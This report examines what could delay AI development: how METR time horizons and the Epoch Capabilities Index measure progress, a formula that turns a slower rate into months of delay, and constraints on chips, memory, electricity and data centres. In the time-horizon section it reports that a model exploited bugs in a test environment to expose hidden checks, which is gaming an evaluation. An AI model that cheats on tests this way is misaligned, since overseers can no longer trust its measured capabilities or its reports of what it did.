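# What could slow down AI development, and by how much

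## What an AI timeline is and how to measure a delay

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a specific milestone, such as finishing a month-long software project without help. Governments, companies and researchers use timelines to decide how soon they need laws, power stations or safety measures. Forecasters commonly extend a measured trend, assuming that whatever drove it will continue. A shortage of chips or electricity, a fall in investment, research problems that prove hard to solve, safety work at AI companies or government action could break that assumption. Estimating how many months any of these obstacles would delay AI requires a milestone, a measure of progress towards it, the current rate of progress on that measure, and an estimate of how much the obstacle would lower that rate.

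### Naming the milestone

Many timelines give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people at most intellectual work. Forecasters disagree about the date partly because they define AGI differently, and an obstacle that delays AGI under one definition may not delay it under another.

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, shows how far apart two milestones can be. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, wanted to know where AI would first have explosive consequences, and thought AI companies were a likely place. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, expected the effects on the wider economy to build up over decades. Cotra pointed out that the date by which AI replaces every job depends on the most conservative adopters, in medicine, law and other heavily regulated fields. A strict licensing rule for medical AI could delay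 that date by years without delaying the first explosive consequences, which were what worried her.

A milestone for estimating delays should specify a task, how reliably the system must do it, and whether the system must exist in a laboratory, be on sale or be in general use. One example is "In a developer's own tests, a model completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 167 hours." This is clumsy, but an observer could tell whether it had been reached.

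### The inputs to progress

The frontier is the set of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, released or not. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the frontier, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict data. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the developer rewards the model for completing tasks well.

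Both stages use compute (processing power). Developers need it to train models (training compute), to test research ideas (experiment compute) and to run finished models (inference compute), and a chip being used for one of these is unavailable for the others. They also need data to train on and researchers to find better algorithms. Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that gives the same capability for less compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares the growth of capability with the growth of training compute to estimate how much of the gain came from more compute and how much from algorithmic progress. The split matters for delays because algorithmic progress could continue even if training compute stopped growing, at least while researchers still had enough compute for their experiments.

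AI systems have become an input to AI development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own, alongside data, human labour and compute. It separates these inputs from the research process and from the outputs, which are improvements in what models can do. The distinction helps avoid a common error, because doubling an input can produce much less than double the output. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside study of how far one developer has got with it.

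At any given time, a shortage of one input, called the binding constraint, tends to limit the pace of AI development. If researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips to run experiments on, hiring more researchers helps little.

### Time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced its measure of progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page on which the organisation keeps its measurements, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks against the clock, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then gives the model six attempts at each task and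 fits a logistic curve to the results. In the usual form of such a curve, the chance of success P on a task of human length t is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^b)

where b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H the chance is one half, and H is the time horizon. Reading the same curve at 80% gives a shorter and more demanding figure.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The model has about even odds across two-hour tasks as a whole, but its odds vary from task to task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The professionals whose times are used to measure the tasks start each one without knowing the project, as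 a new hire would. Someone who already knows the project would be quicker, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than a day's work by an experienced employee.

The 2025 paper found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown by a factor of 3.3 a year. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger suite of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, with results generally within the old margins of error. Progress since 2024 has been faster. A forum post on the new data, *METR Time Horizons*, put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly a factor of ten a year. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's earlier plot, or a factor of eight a year. The calculations below use a doubling time of four months.

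The task suite has since become too easy to measure the most capable models reliably. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. If few tasks are long enough for a model to fail, the suite cannot show the task length at which its success rate falls to one half. Cheating also makes the estimates harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended heavily on how the evaluators treated runs in which the model had exploited bugs in the test environment, for instance to expose a hidden set of checks. METR caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent set-up.

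On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which relays an account in *MIT Technology Review*, the update includes far longer tasks than before and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

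Measurements from real workplaces show shorter horizons. In October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam argues from such figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than an extension of METR's trend would predict. His argument about the level is strong, but the one about growth is weaker because OpenAI's task mix is not fixed. The company warns that employees may have changed the tasks they hand over as the models improved, according to *OpenAI's AI agents already complete 46% of short research tasks on their own* (iXBT, 2026, in Russian). If they now delegate harder work, the success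 rate understates the models' improvement.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard test, and once every leading model scores near 100% on it, it can no longer rank them. Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October 2025 to get around this. The index combines each model's results on at least four benchmarks, from a pool of more than three dozen, into a single score. Epoch sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

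Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and get much of their ability from RL. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. iXBT reported that scores on OpenAI's internal version of the index have risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, though newer versions of both models had overtaken them by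 November 2026.

The index is an unreliable measure of pace over short periods. OpenAI's o1 held the record at 142.7 from 17 December 2024 until 31 March 2025, when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 144.6. That was a pace of about 7 points a year, which could have suggested that progress had halved. Sixteen days later OpenAI released o3 at 147.1, which raised the pace since o1 to 13 points a year. Individual scores are also uncertain. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the leader in June 2026, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. That range equals five and a half months of progress at the current rate, so a delay of two or three months will not show up in one model's score.

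Scores also change when Epoch revises how it calculates them. For example, Epoch adopted a new statistical model, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty. A comparison between two dates should therefore use scores from the same edition of the index.

More basically, Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so a steady 14 points a year may not be a steady gain in capability. The objection applies to the time horizon too. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon when it tests for acceleration, which turns each doubling into an equal step, but going from one hour to two may not be as hard as going from 100 to 200. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable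 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from Epoch's office, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

These faults are tolerable for estimating a delay only if the distance to the milestone, the normal rate and the fall in the rate all come from the same measure. If the number of ECI points gained per year falls by a third, the number of doublings per year may not fall by the same proportion.

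### How an obstacle can act on progress

A one-off delay is a halt after which progress resumes at its old rate. If every frontier developer stopped all work for three months and then carried on as before, each later milestone would arrive three months late, whether it had been one year away or ten.

A rate reduction is a lasting fall in the speed of progress, and it delays distant milestones more than near ones. For example, if research needs ever more compute and the supply starts to grow more slowly, a milestone that was close arrives a few weeks late, while one that was five years away may arrive years late.

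A ceiling is a level that progress cannot pass while the constraint lasts. For example, models might be unable to learn a skill without data that nobody has collected. A ceiling does not delay the milestones below it, but those above it cannot be reached until someone removes the constraint. The past trend cannot be used to predict when that will happen.

These kinds of slowdown are hard for outsiders to tell apart in the first few months, because each produces the same flat stretch in the data. Reports of "a slowdown" often don't specify which kind, and for a milestone several years away, that can affect the estimate more than any other input.

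### Training, release and adoption

An obstacle can delay a new model's training, its public release, or its adoption (use in ordinary work). A delay to one of these may not delay the others by the same amount. For example, before a release, a developer adds safeguards, which are training, filters and monitoring meant to prevent misuse. It also tests them against jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. If this work takes two months longer than planned, customers get the model two months late, but the company's own researchers may already be using it.

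Public data can show a slowdown that is not happening, or hide an acceleration. METR's page covers only public models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than any they sell. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could think Anthropic's pace had not changed apart from a single jump, but that the internal models clearly show an acceleration.

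A late release can slow research if the developer needs the revenue or if models have to learn from use. Narayanan thinks many applications require learning from use. For example, he argues that a travel-booking agent has to encounter failures in real organisations before it becomes reliable, which limits how fast it can improve. Cotra asked whether models might instead learn such skills from games, code, simulated settings and use inside the AI companies, and then transfer them. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer of this kind would count heavily against his thesis. A late release probably causes little delay to a milestone in software or AI research, where a developer can generate tasks and check the answers in-house. The delay could be a good deal longer for a milestone that involves dealing with the public.

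Adoption can lag behind both. A hospital that waits three years to buy a diagnostic model delays AI's effects on medicine but barely slows frontier AI development.

### From a slower rate to months of delay

Suppose that a milestone lies N doublings of the time horizon away and that each doubling takes d months. Without an obstacle the milestone arrives after N × d months. If the rate falls to a fraction s of its former value, each doubling takes d/s months, and the milestone arrives after N × d/s. The delay is the difference:

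delay = N × d × (1/s − 1)

This example illustrates the rule and is not a forecast. It starts from 16 hours because that is the upper end of the range METR could measure reliably with its earlier suite. A forecaster who thinks today's best models have a longer horizon would start from there and count fewer doublings. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4, doublings. At four months per doubling, that is 13.5 months. If the rate falls by a third, s is 2/3, the bracket equals one half, and the delay is 6.8 months. For a working year of 2,000 hours, the same fall in the rate causes a delay of about 14 months.

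| Milestone | Doublings from 16 hours | Months with no obstacle | Months added if the rate falls by a third | Months added if the rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 13.5 |
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 27.9 | 13.9 | 27.9 |

The same method works with the ECI, using points instead of doublings. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, a milestone 14 points above it is one year away. Slowing that rate by a third would delay the milestone by six months.

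If a temporary slowdown reduces progress to a fraction s of its normal rate for T months, it delays any milestone after that period by T × (1 − s) months. For example, a year at two thirds of the normal rate delays later milestones by four months. A complete halt (s = 0) delays them by the full T months, which is the same as a one-off delay.

The hardest part of applying the rule is estimating s, the fraction by which overall progress slows, because claims usually concern an input ("chip supply will grow half as fast"). Suppose, again only as an illustration, that growth in compute accounts for half of progress and software for the other half, and that the two add up. Halving the growth of compute then lowers the overall rate by a quarter, which delays the 167-hour milestone by 4.5 months. Mistakenly setting s to one half would give a delay of 13.5 months.

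The normal rate has to be chosen just as carefully. *METR Time Horizons* describes a scenario in which RL has temporarily sped up progress, and the doubling time returns from three and a half months to seven by 2027. Progress would then be half as fast as the recent trend, so every later milestone would take twice as long to reach. But there would be no delay relative to the trend since 2019, and two years of faster progress would have put models about two years ahead of it. Both descriptions are correct, so an estimate of delay is hard to interpret unless its author states the baseline.

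The rule also holds d constant. If AI systems speed up research as they improve, d shrinks over time, and an early halt postpones the research help from later systems. Delays could then be longer or shorter than those calculated with the rule, depending on when the obstacle appears and whether it also slows that help.

### What to ask of a claimed constraint

A constraint delays AI development only when it limits the pace of progress. A shortage that begins in 2029 cannot delay a milestone due in 2027, and an input can be expensive without holding development back. Projects standing idle for lack of one input while the others are plentiful would be evidence that it is the limiting one. Removing that constraint may speed up development only until another takes hold, so separate estimates for chips, electricity and money should not be added up as if each acted alone.

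When compute or labour is scarce, better algorithms can replace some of the compute and coding agents some of the labour. OpenAI asked its researchers, in separate questions, how much of their team's compute and how much of its headcount they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of compute and 40% of headcount. These are opinions about a hypothetical trade, so they are weak evidence about output, but they suggest that people close to the work think a good deal of substitution is possible.

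The length of a delay also depends on how many developers the constraint affects. If it stops only one, the frontier slows until a competitor catches up. The two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 is less than two months of progress at the current pace, so stopping OpenAI alone at the time of those scores might have held back the public frontier by about that much. This estimate assumes that Anthropic would have continued at the normal rate, and it excludes anything either company had not released. A nationwide electricity shortage would leave far fewer competitors free to catch up.

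Finally, measuring a delay requires establishing what would have happened without the constraint. Companies miss release dates for ordinary reasons, and a developer that pauses training to improve security may use the same weeks to fix software it had to fix anyway. If a model comes out three months late after a safety review, but unfinished engineering would have delayed it by two months without the review, the review added one month of delay.

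## Chips, memory, electricity and data centres

A frontier developer needs chips, and buildings with enough electricity to run them. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Some evidence suggests a further slowdown, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Even the present pace requires chip factories, memory makers, power companies and builders to expand, and any of them could become the bottleneck.

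### Chip fabrication and packaging

A frontier AI chip combines a logic die, which does the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which hold the model's data close by. Advanced packaging joins them on a shared base. The main packaging process, CoWoS, belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes most of the advanced logic. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. These companies can get more logic by outbidding the makers of phones and PCs. But they already use nearly all the packaging and HBM, so to get more of those, as Epoch AI points out, they have to wait for new capacity.

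TSMC's packaging capacity has grown quickly. SoftwareSeni's *TSMC CoWoS Packaging the Silent Bottleneck in the AI Chip Supply Chain* puts it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023, 35,000 to 40,000 at the end of 2024, and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, though this is a vendor's blog post and so a weak source. Using the midpoints, capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the first year and 1.9 in the second. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* (2026) cites an estimate from market researcher TrendForce that TSMC's shortfall would narrow from about 20% early in 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

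Logic chips are becoming scarcer. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported in March a shortage of wafers for N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and Epoch AI expects advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck over the next few years. A new factory takes years to build, but AI companies can take supply from other customers. Raising their share of advanced logic from 12% to 48% would by itself quadruple their supply, enough for 18 months of growth at the present rate. They can probably take less than that, because AI chips need the newest processes, which other customers also want.

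Production can still jump when the parts are available. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, rose by about 65% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to roughly 800,000. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power shipped doubled, because the newer chips are more powerful.

### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is a stacked form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, and both need the same kind of wafers. SK Hynix, a South Korean company, has roughly 57% of the HBM market. Its parent group's chairman, Chey Tae-won, said early in 2026 that the industry's wafer supply was more than 20% below demand. He expected the shortage to last another four to five years because increasing wafer supply takes at least that long (Tom's Hardware, *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*, 2026).

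SK Hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, was more pessimistic in July. He told Reuters that 2027 would be the worst year for supply in the memory industry's history and that demand would exceed his company's capacity beyond 2030, as CNA's *SK Hynix CEO sees worst-ever memory supply shortage in 2027* (2026) reports. In October the company again warned that the shortage could last through 2030.

New plants seem unlikely to ease the memory shortage much before 2028. SK Hynix aims to finish an HBM packaging and testing plant at Cheongju by the end of 2027, Samsung's next DRAM plant should open by 2028, and Micron expects no output from its planned Hiroshima plant before 2028. SK Hynix has also broken ground in Indiana, which it wants to make a major American base for HBM by 2030, according to Eastmoney's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026).

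SK Hynix benefits when its customers expect a long memory shortage, so its forecast that the shortage will last until 2030 needs other support. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that customers have signed long-term agreements for more than half of the company's capacity in 2027 and 2028. It also reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the company made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%, which would be hard to sustain if buyers could easily get memory elsewhere. But the company's shares were worth about half their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow. If it did, the shortage could end well before 2030 even if no new plants were built.

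A long shortage would not necessarily slow the growth of compute. If AI companies could get only 80% of the compute they wanted, they would be log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32, doublings behind, which is about three months at nine months per doubling. If the gap stayed at 20%, the lag would stay at three months. Compute would grow more slowly only while the gap widened, and Kwak expects it to widen in 2027. AI companies may also be less short of memory than the industry as a whole, because memory makers have moved production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. The research firm Gartner projected that worldwide PC shipments would fall by 10.4% in 2026 and smartphone shipments by 8.4%, as memory prices rose.

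### Electricity

The world's AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the electrical capacity that the computing hardware needs. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. San Diego, by comparison, uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI says that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling and other equipment raise a site's total power needs roughly 20 to 40% above its IT power.

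The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, but the projects now under way would not continue that pace. The largest project that Epoch AI lists, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in May 2028. That would raise the record from 1,037 MW in 19 months, which is a doubling every 17 months. On the old trend, the record in May 2028 would be about 3,800 MW. The apparent slowdown may only reflect projects missing from the list, since Epoch AI includes a project only after construction has started. A site that breaks ground in early 2027 could still open before the end of 2028.

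Compute can grow faster than electricity supply because newer chips do more computing per watt. Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. By that measure, the record for a single site has doubled every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. This implies that compute per watt rises by about 40% a year, which matches the improvement in AI hardware given in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If the computing capacity of chips sold grows 2.5 times a year and compute per watt grows 1.4 times, the electricity needed for each year's new chips grows about 1.8 times.

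The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Epoch AI forecast in 2025 that AI power capacity in the United States could grow from about 5 gigawatts (GW) to more than 50 GW by 2030, as Modern Power Systems reports. Tenfold growth in five years is 58% a year. With the same gain in efficiency, compute could grow about 2.2 times a year, slightly slower than chip sales have been growing. EPRI and Epoch AI also expected a leading training run to need more than 4 GW by 2030, though Epoch AI warned that it had not modelled in detail whether suppliers could deliver that much.

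### The Texas pause

The wait for a grid connection varies by grid, and the number of requests doesn't reliably predict how much electricity data centres will use. By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects wanted to connect to the grid run by the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). They asked for over 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). The grid's record peak demand was 91 GW.

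On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT and the Public Utility Commission of Texas to audit all data centres in the process of connecting to the grid. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, its first group study of large power users, and stopped giving data centres and crypto mines of 75 MW or more approval to switch on. National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) identifies two likely exemptions: projects in the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, such as El Paso, and sites that generate all their own power and do not connect to the grid.

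A second order, on 21 September, told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. It could affect sites exempt from the first order, because gas turbines need air permits. The regulator had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, but the grid pause seems to have continued, since National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that no public notice had lifted it by 28 November. ERCOT's audit findings are due on 10 December, and the commissioners are scheduled to discuss them a week later.

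A project that was ready to connect in early August would lose four and a half months if the pause ended at that meeting. Projects due in 2028 could lose much less time, because they can keep building while they wait. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, since ERCOT had already planned to audit several proposals (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).

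The pause has probably had little effect on the frontier so far, because the five largest sites by planned capacity on Epoch AI's November list are all outside Texas. A long extension would matter more. Texas has big projects due in 2027, including Microsoft's expansion at Abilene, which in June Epoch AI expected to reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents by November 2027.

ERCOT's sorting of projects in September shows how far the 474 GW overstated serious demand. It conditionally put 204 projects, with 66.4 GW, in its top tier and 158 more, with 127.9 GW, in a second tier for further study. It excluded 373 projects, with 302.2 GW, from the study. Most large projects had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt to take part, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). For a 1 GW site that is $50 million, which is small compared with the tens of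 billions of dollars that Epoch AI says such facilities cost. Still, the top tier's 66.4 GW would be enough to power more than 50 sites the size of New Carlisle.

### Construction and local limits

The largest data centres take less than two years to go from empty land to operation. Epoch AI's records show that Colossus 2 had no computing capacity at the end of February 2025 and could draw 946 MW by mid-June 2026. These times may be slightly too short, because Epoch AI dates each milestone to the earliest point when it expects a site to have reached it.

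Dates for unfinished sites often move. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected the next expansion at New Carlisle that month, but its September edition put the next expansion in October. If both entries refer to the same buildings, the work slipped by four months. A delay like this hardly affects world supply, but it can delay a developer that was counting on the site for its next model.

Residents and local authorities can also delay or stop a site, usually over its effects on the area. The Texas audit covers developers' water use and cooling, and their plans to limit noise, light and traffic. A developer refused in one county will often move the project elsewhere, but has to find new land and power. This delays AI development much less than it delays that site, unless many places refuse at once. A statewide halt leaves fewer alternatives, but the Texas permit pause lasted only eight weeks.

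### Which constraint binds now

In a 2024 study of AI training to 2030, Epoch AI named electricity and chip production as the biggest obstacles. Some evidence supports the claim that electricity is now the binding constraint. Requests to connect to the Texas grid far exceed what it can supply, known projects would not keep the single-site record growing at its past rate, and Ganglani reports that investors worry about continued bottlenecks in data centre construction.

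Companies seldom publish how many of their chips lack a power connection or how many finished data centres lack chips, so shortages have to be inferred from prices. In March, Chiam and colleagues found that on-demand rental prices were still rising even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. This shows that compute is scarce, but not which input is responsible. SK Hynix's 80% margin and advance sales point to memory.

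Memory is the most likely limit on new compute at the end of 2026, and advanced logic chips are almost as likely. Electricity limits particular sites and regions. It could become the general limit around 2028 if new memory plants open on time and grids expand more slowly than the memory supply. Reports of large stocks of uninstalled chips would be a good reason to reconsider whether memory is the main limit.

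| Stage | Position in 2026 | Time to add more | Outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic | Newest processes short | Years for a new factory, less by outbidding others | Tighter over the next few years (Epoch AI) |
| Packaging | Shortfall narrowing to about 10% | Capacity nearly doubled in 2025 | Easing (TechSoda) |
| High-bandwidth memory | Wafer supply over 20% below demand | Four to five years for more wafers | Short through 2030 (SK Hynix) |
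| Electricity | Texas approvals paused since August | Varies by grid | Over 50 GW for AI in the US by 2030 (EPRI and Epoch AI) |
| Construction | Largest site about 1,037 MW | Under two years | Largest site 2,263 MW in 2028 (Epoch AI) |

### How large a training run the sites allow

When Epoch AI made its projection in 2024, companies were discussing campuses of 1 to 5 GW by 2030. Epoch AI calculated that these would support training runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a chip performs. GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's headline figure was a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's, according to The Decoder's *AI scaling could increase by a factor of 10,000 by 2030*. New Carlisle passed 1 GW in October 2026, reaching the low end of that power range about four years early.

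The size of run that a site could support depends on its chips and how long they run:

operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. In June, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. At an assumed 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 7 × 10²⁷ operations in six months, or 350 times GPT-4's total. Meta's Hyperion, due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, could perform about 2.3 × 10²⁸ in the same time. For a single site to reach 2 × 10²⁹ would take another 3.1 doublings, which at seven months each would be complete in late 2029. The 2024 projection is therefore still achievable, but with little room for delay. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) likewise argued that existing trends could continue to 2030, though it listed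 shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

These figures are upper limits, because developers have other uses for their chips. Josh You of Epoch AI calculated that a pretraining run with 100 times the compute of an earlier generation would have needed 800,000 H100s for months. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that OpenAI would have had to use around half its chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and test ideas. So the absence of a giant training run is not in itself evidence that OpenAI lacked the hardware for one.

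### Ways round a shortage

A developer can generate electricity on site instead of waiting for a grid connection. Lawyers writing for Mondaq advised developers who needed power quickly to consider starting operations without going through ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. On-site generation requires turbines, fuel and permits, so it shortens the wait only if those are quicker to get than a grid connection.

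Spreading a training run over several sites avoids the need for one enormous grid connection. Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. In pretraining, the sites have to exchange updates to the model constantly, which requires very fast links. Reinforcement learning suits separate sites better, because much of the work is attempting tasks, which each site can do by itself. Spreading out the work helps with a local shortage of electricity but not with a worldwide shortage of memory.

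Developers can also train for longer. Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a year around 2029, with a 90% interval from 2026 to 2036. It thinks runs longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. Once developers stop lengthening their runs, training compute will grow more slowly unless they add hardware faster.

Better chips do more with the same memory and electricity, and counts of raw computing power can miss part of the gain. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6 times. The larger figure applies to running models, so it doesn't mean developers could train a model 4.6 times as large. The added capacity can still help research indirectly, because chips that serve customers more efficiently leave others free for experiments. More efficient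 algorithms have a similar effect.

Finally, frontier developers can take a larger share of the world's supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of AI compute in 2025. If their share rose from 25% to 50%, their compute would double without any new factory, a gain equal to nine months of growth in chip sales. A shortage would therefore slow frontier development less than AI as a whole, as long as these companies can outbid everyone else.

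### Losing Taiwan's output

A blockade, a war or a severe earthquake could stop TSMC's production in Taiwan. Other countries could not quickly replace that production, and memory from South Korea would be of little use without logic dies and packaging. The American government finalised a $6.6 billion award for TSMC's factories in Arizona in November 2024. According to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*, US policy has reduced some of the exposure to Taiwan, but production is still concentrated there.

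Chips already installed elsewhere would keep running, so AI development would slow but not stop. If compute accounts for half of progress and the other half continues as before, a year without new chips would delay later milestones by about six months, and three years would delay them by about 18 months. Frontier developers could postpone part of the slowdown by renting chips from other users. Going from a quarter of the world's compute to all of it would give them two doublings, or 18 months of growth, but in practice they would get much less. The delay could also be longer than these estimates, because algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments.

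The risk of losing Taiwan's chip output is best treated as a separate scenario with its own probability. A small chance of this loss hardly changes a forecast's median date, but it makes very late dates more likely.

### Announced and running capacity

Suppose that a developer has 2 GW running and plans to have 6 GW a year later. Two of the four new gigawatts arrive late, so it ends the year with 4 GW. It has doubled its capacity instead of tripling it. The shortfall looks different depending on the measure:

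| Measure | Planned | Actual | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity at the end of the year | 6 GW | 4 GW | 33% |
| Capacity added | 4 GW | 2 GW | 50% |
| Growth in doublings | 1.58 | 1.00 | 37% |

The last row suits a forecast based on doublings. The planned growth is log₂(6/2), or 1.58 doublings, and the actual growth is log₂(4/2), or 1 doubling, which is 37% lower. If compute accounts for half of progress, overall progress that year is about 18% slower, and later milestones arrive about two months late. If the missing 2 GW start running a few months into the next year, the developer can recover some of that time.

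The 6 GW that the developer announced may not all be running, and counting them as if they were is the most common error. In May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI's Stargate programme had reached about 7 GW of planned capacity. Six months later, its Abilene site could draw 824 MW for computing, about an eighth of the planned total before allowing for cooling. Some of the capacity that can draw power may also be idle, for instance while engineers install chips.

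Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) estimates that developers will build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and that half of those will reach their planned capacity, so about 25% of the planned power will come into use. If this rough correction applied to the example, only one of the four new gigawatts would arrive, and growth, measured in doublings, would be 63% below plan. The correction is too large for a site already under construction, because the estimate covers proposals in general.

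Counting requested projects as if they were already running can also make a delay look larger than it is. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, excluded 302 GW of requests from its study, more than three times the grid's record peak demand. But forecasters who had never counted those projects as running had no reason to change their dates.

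## Whether spending on compute can keep growing

Even if chip factories and power stations expand on time, someone has to pay for the compute. A frontier developer can use revenue from customers, borrow, or sell shares to investors. Lenders and shareholders expect future revenue to repay them, so spending can exceed revenue for some years but not indefinitely.

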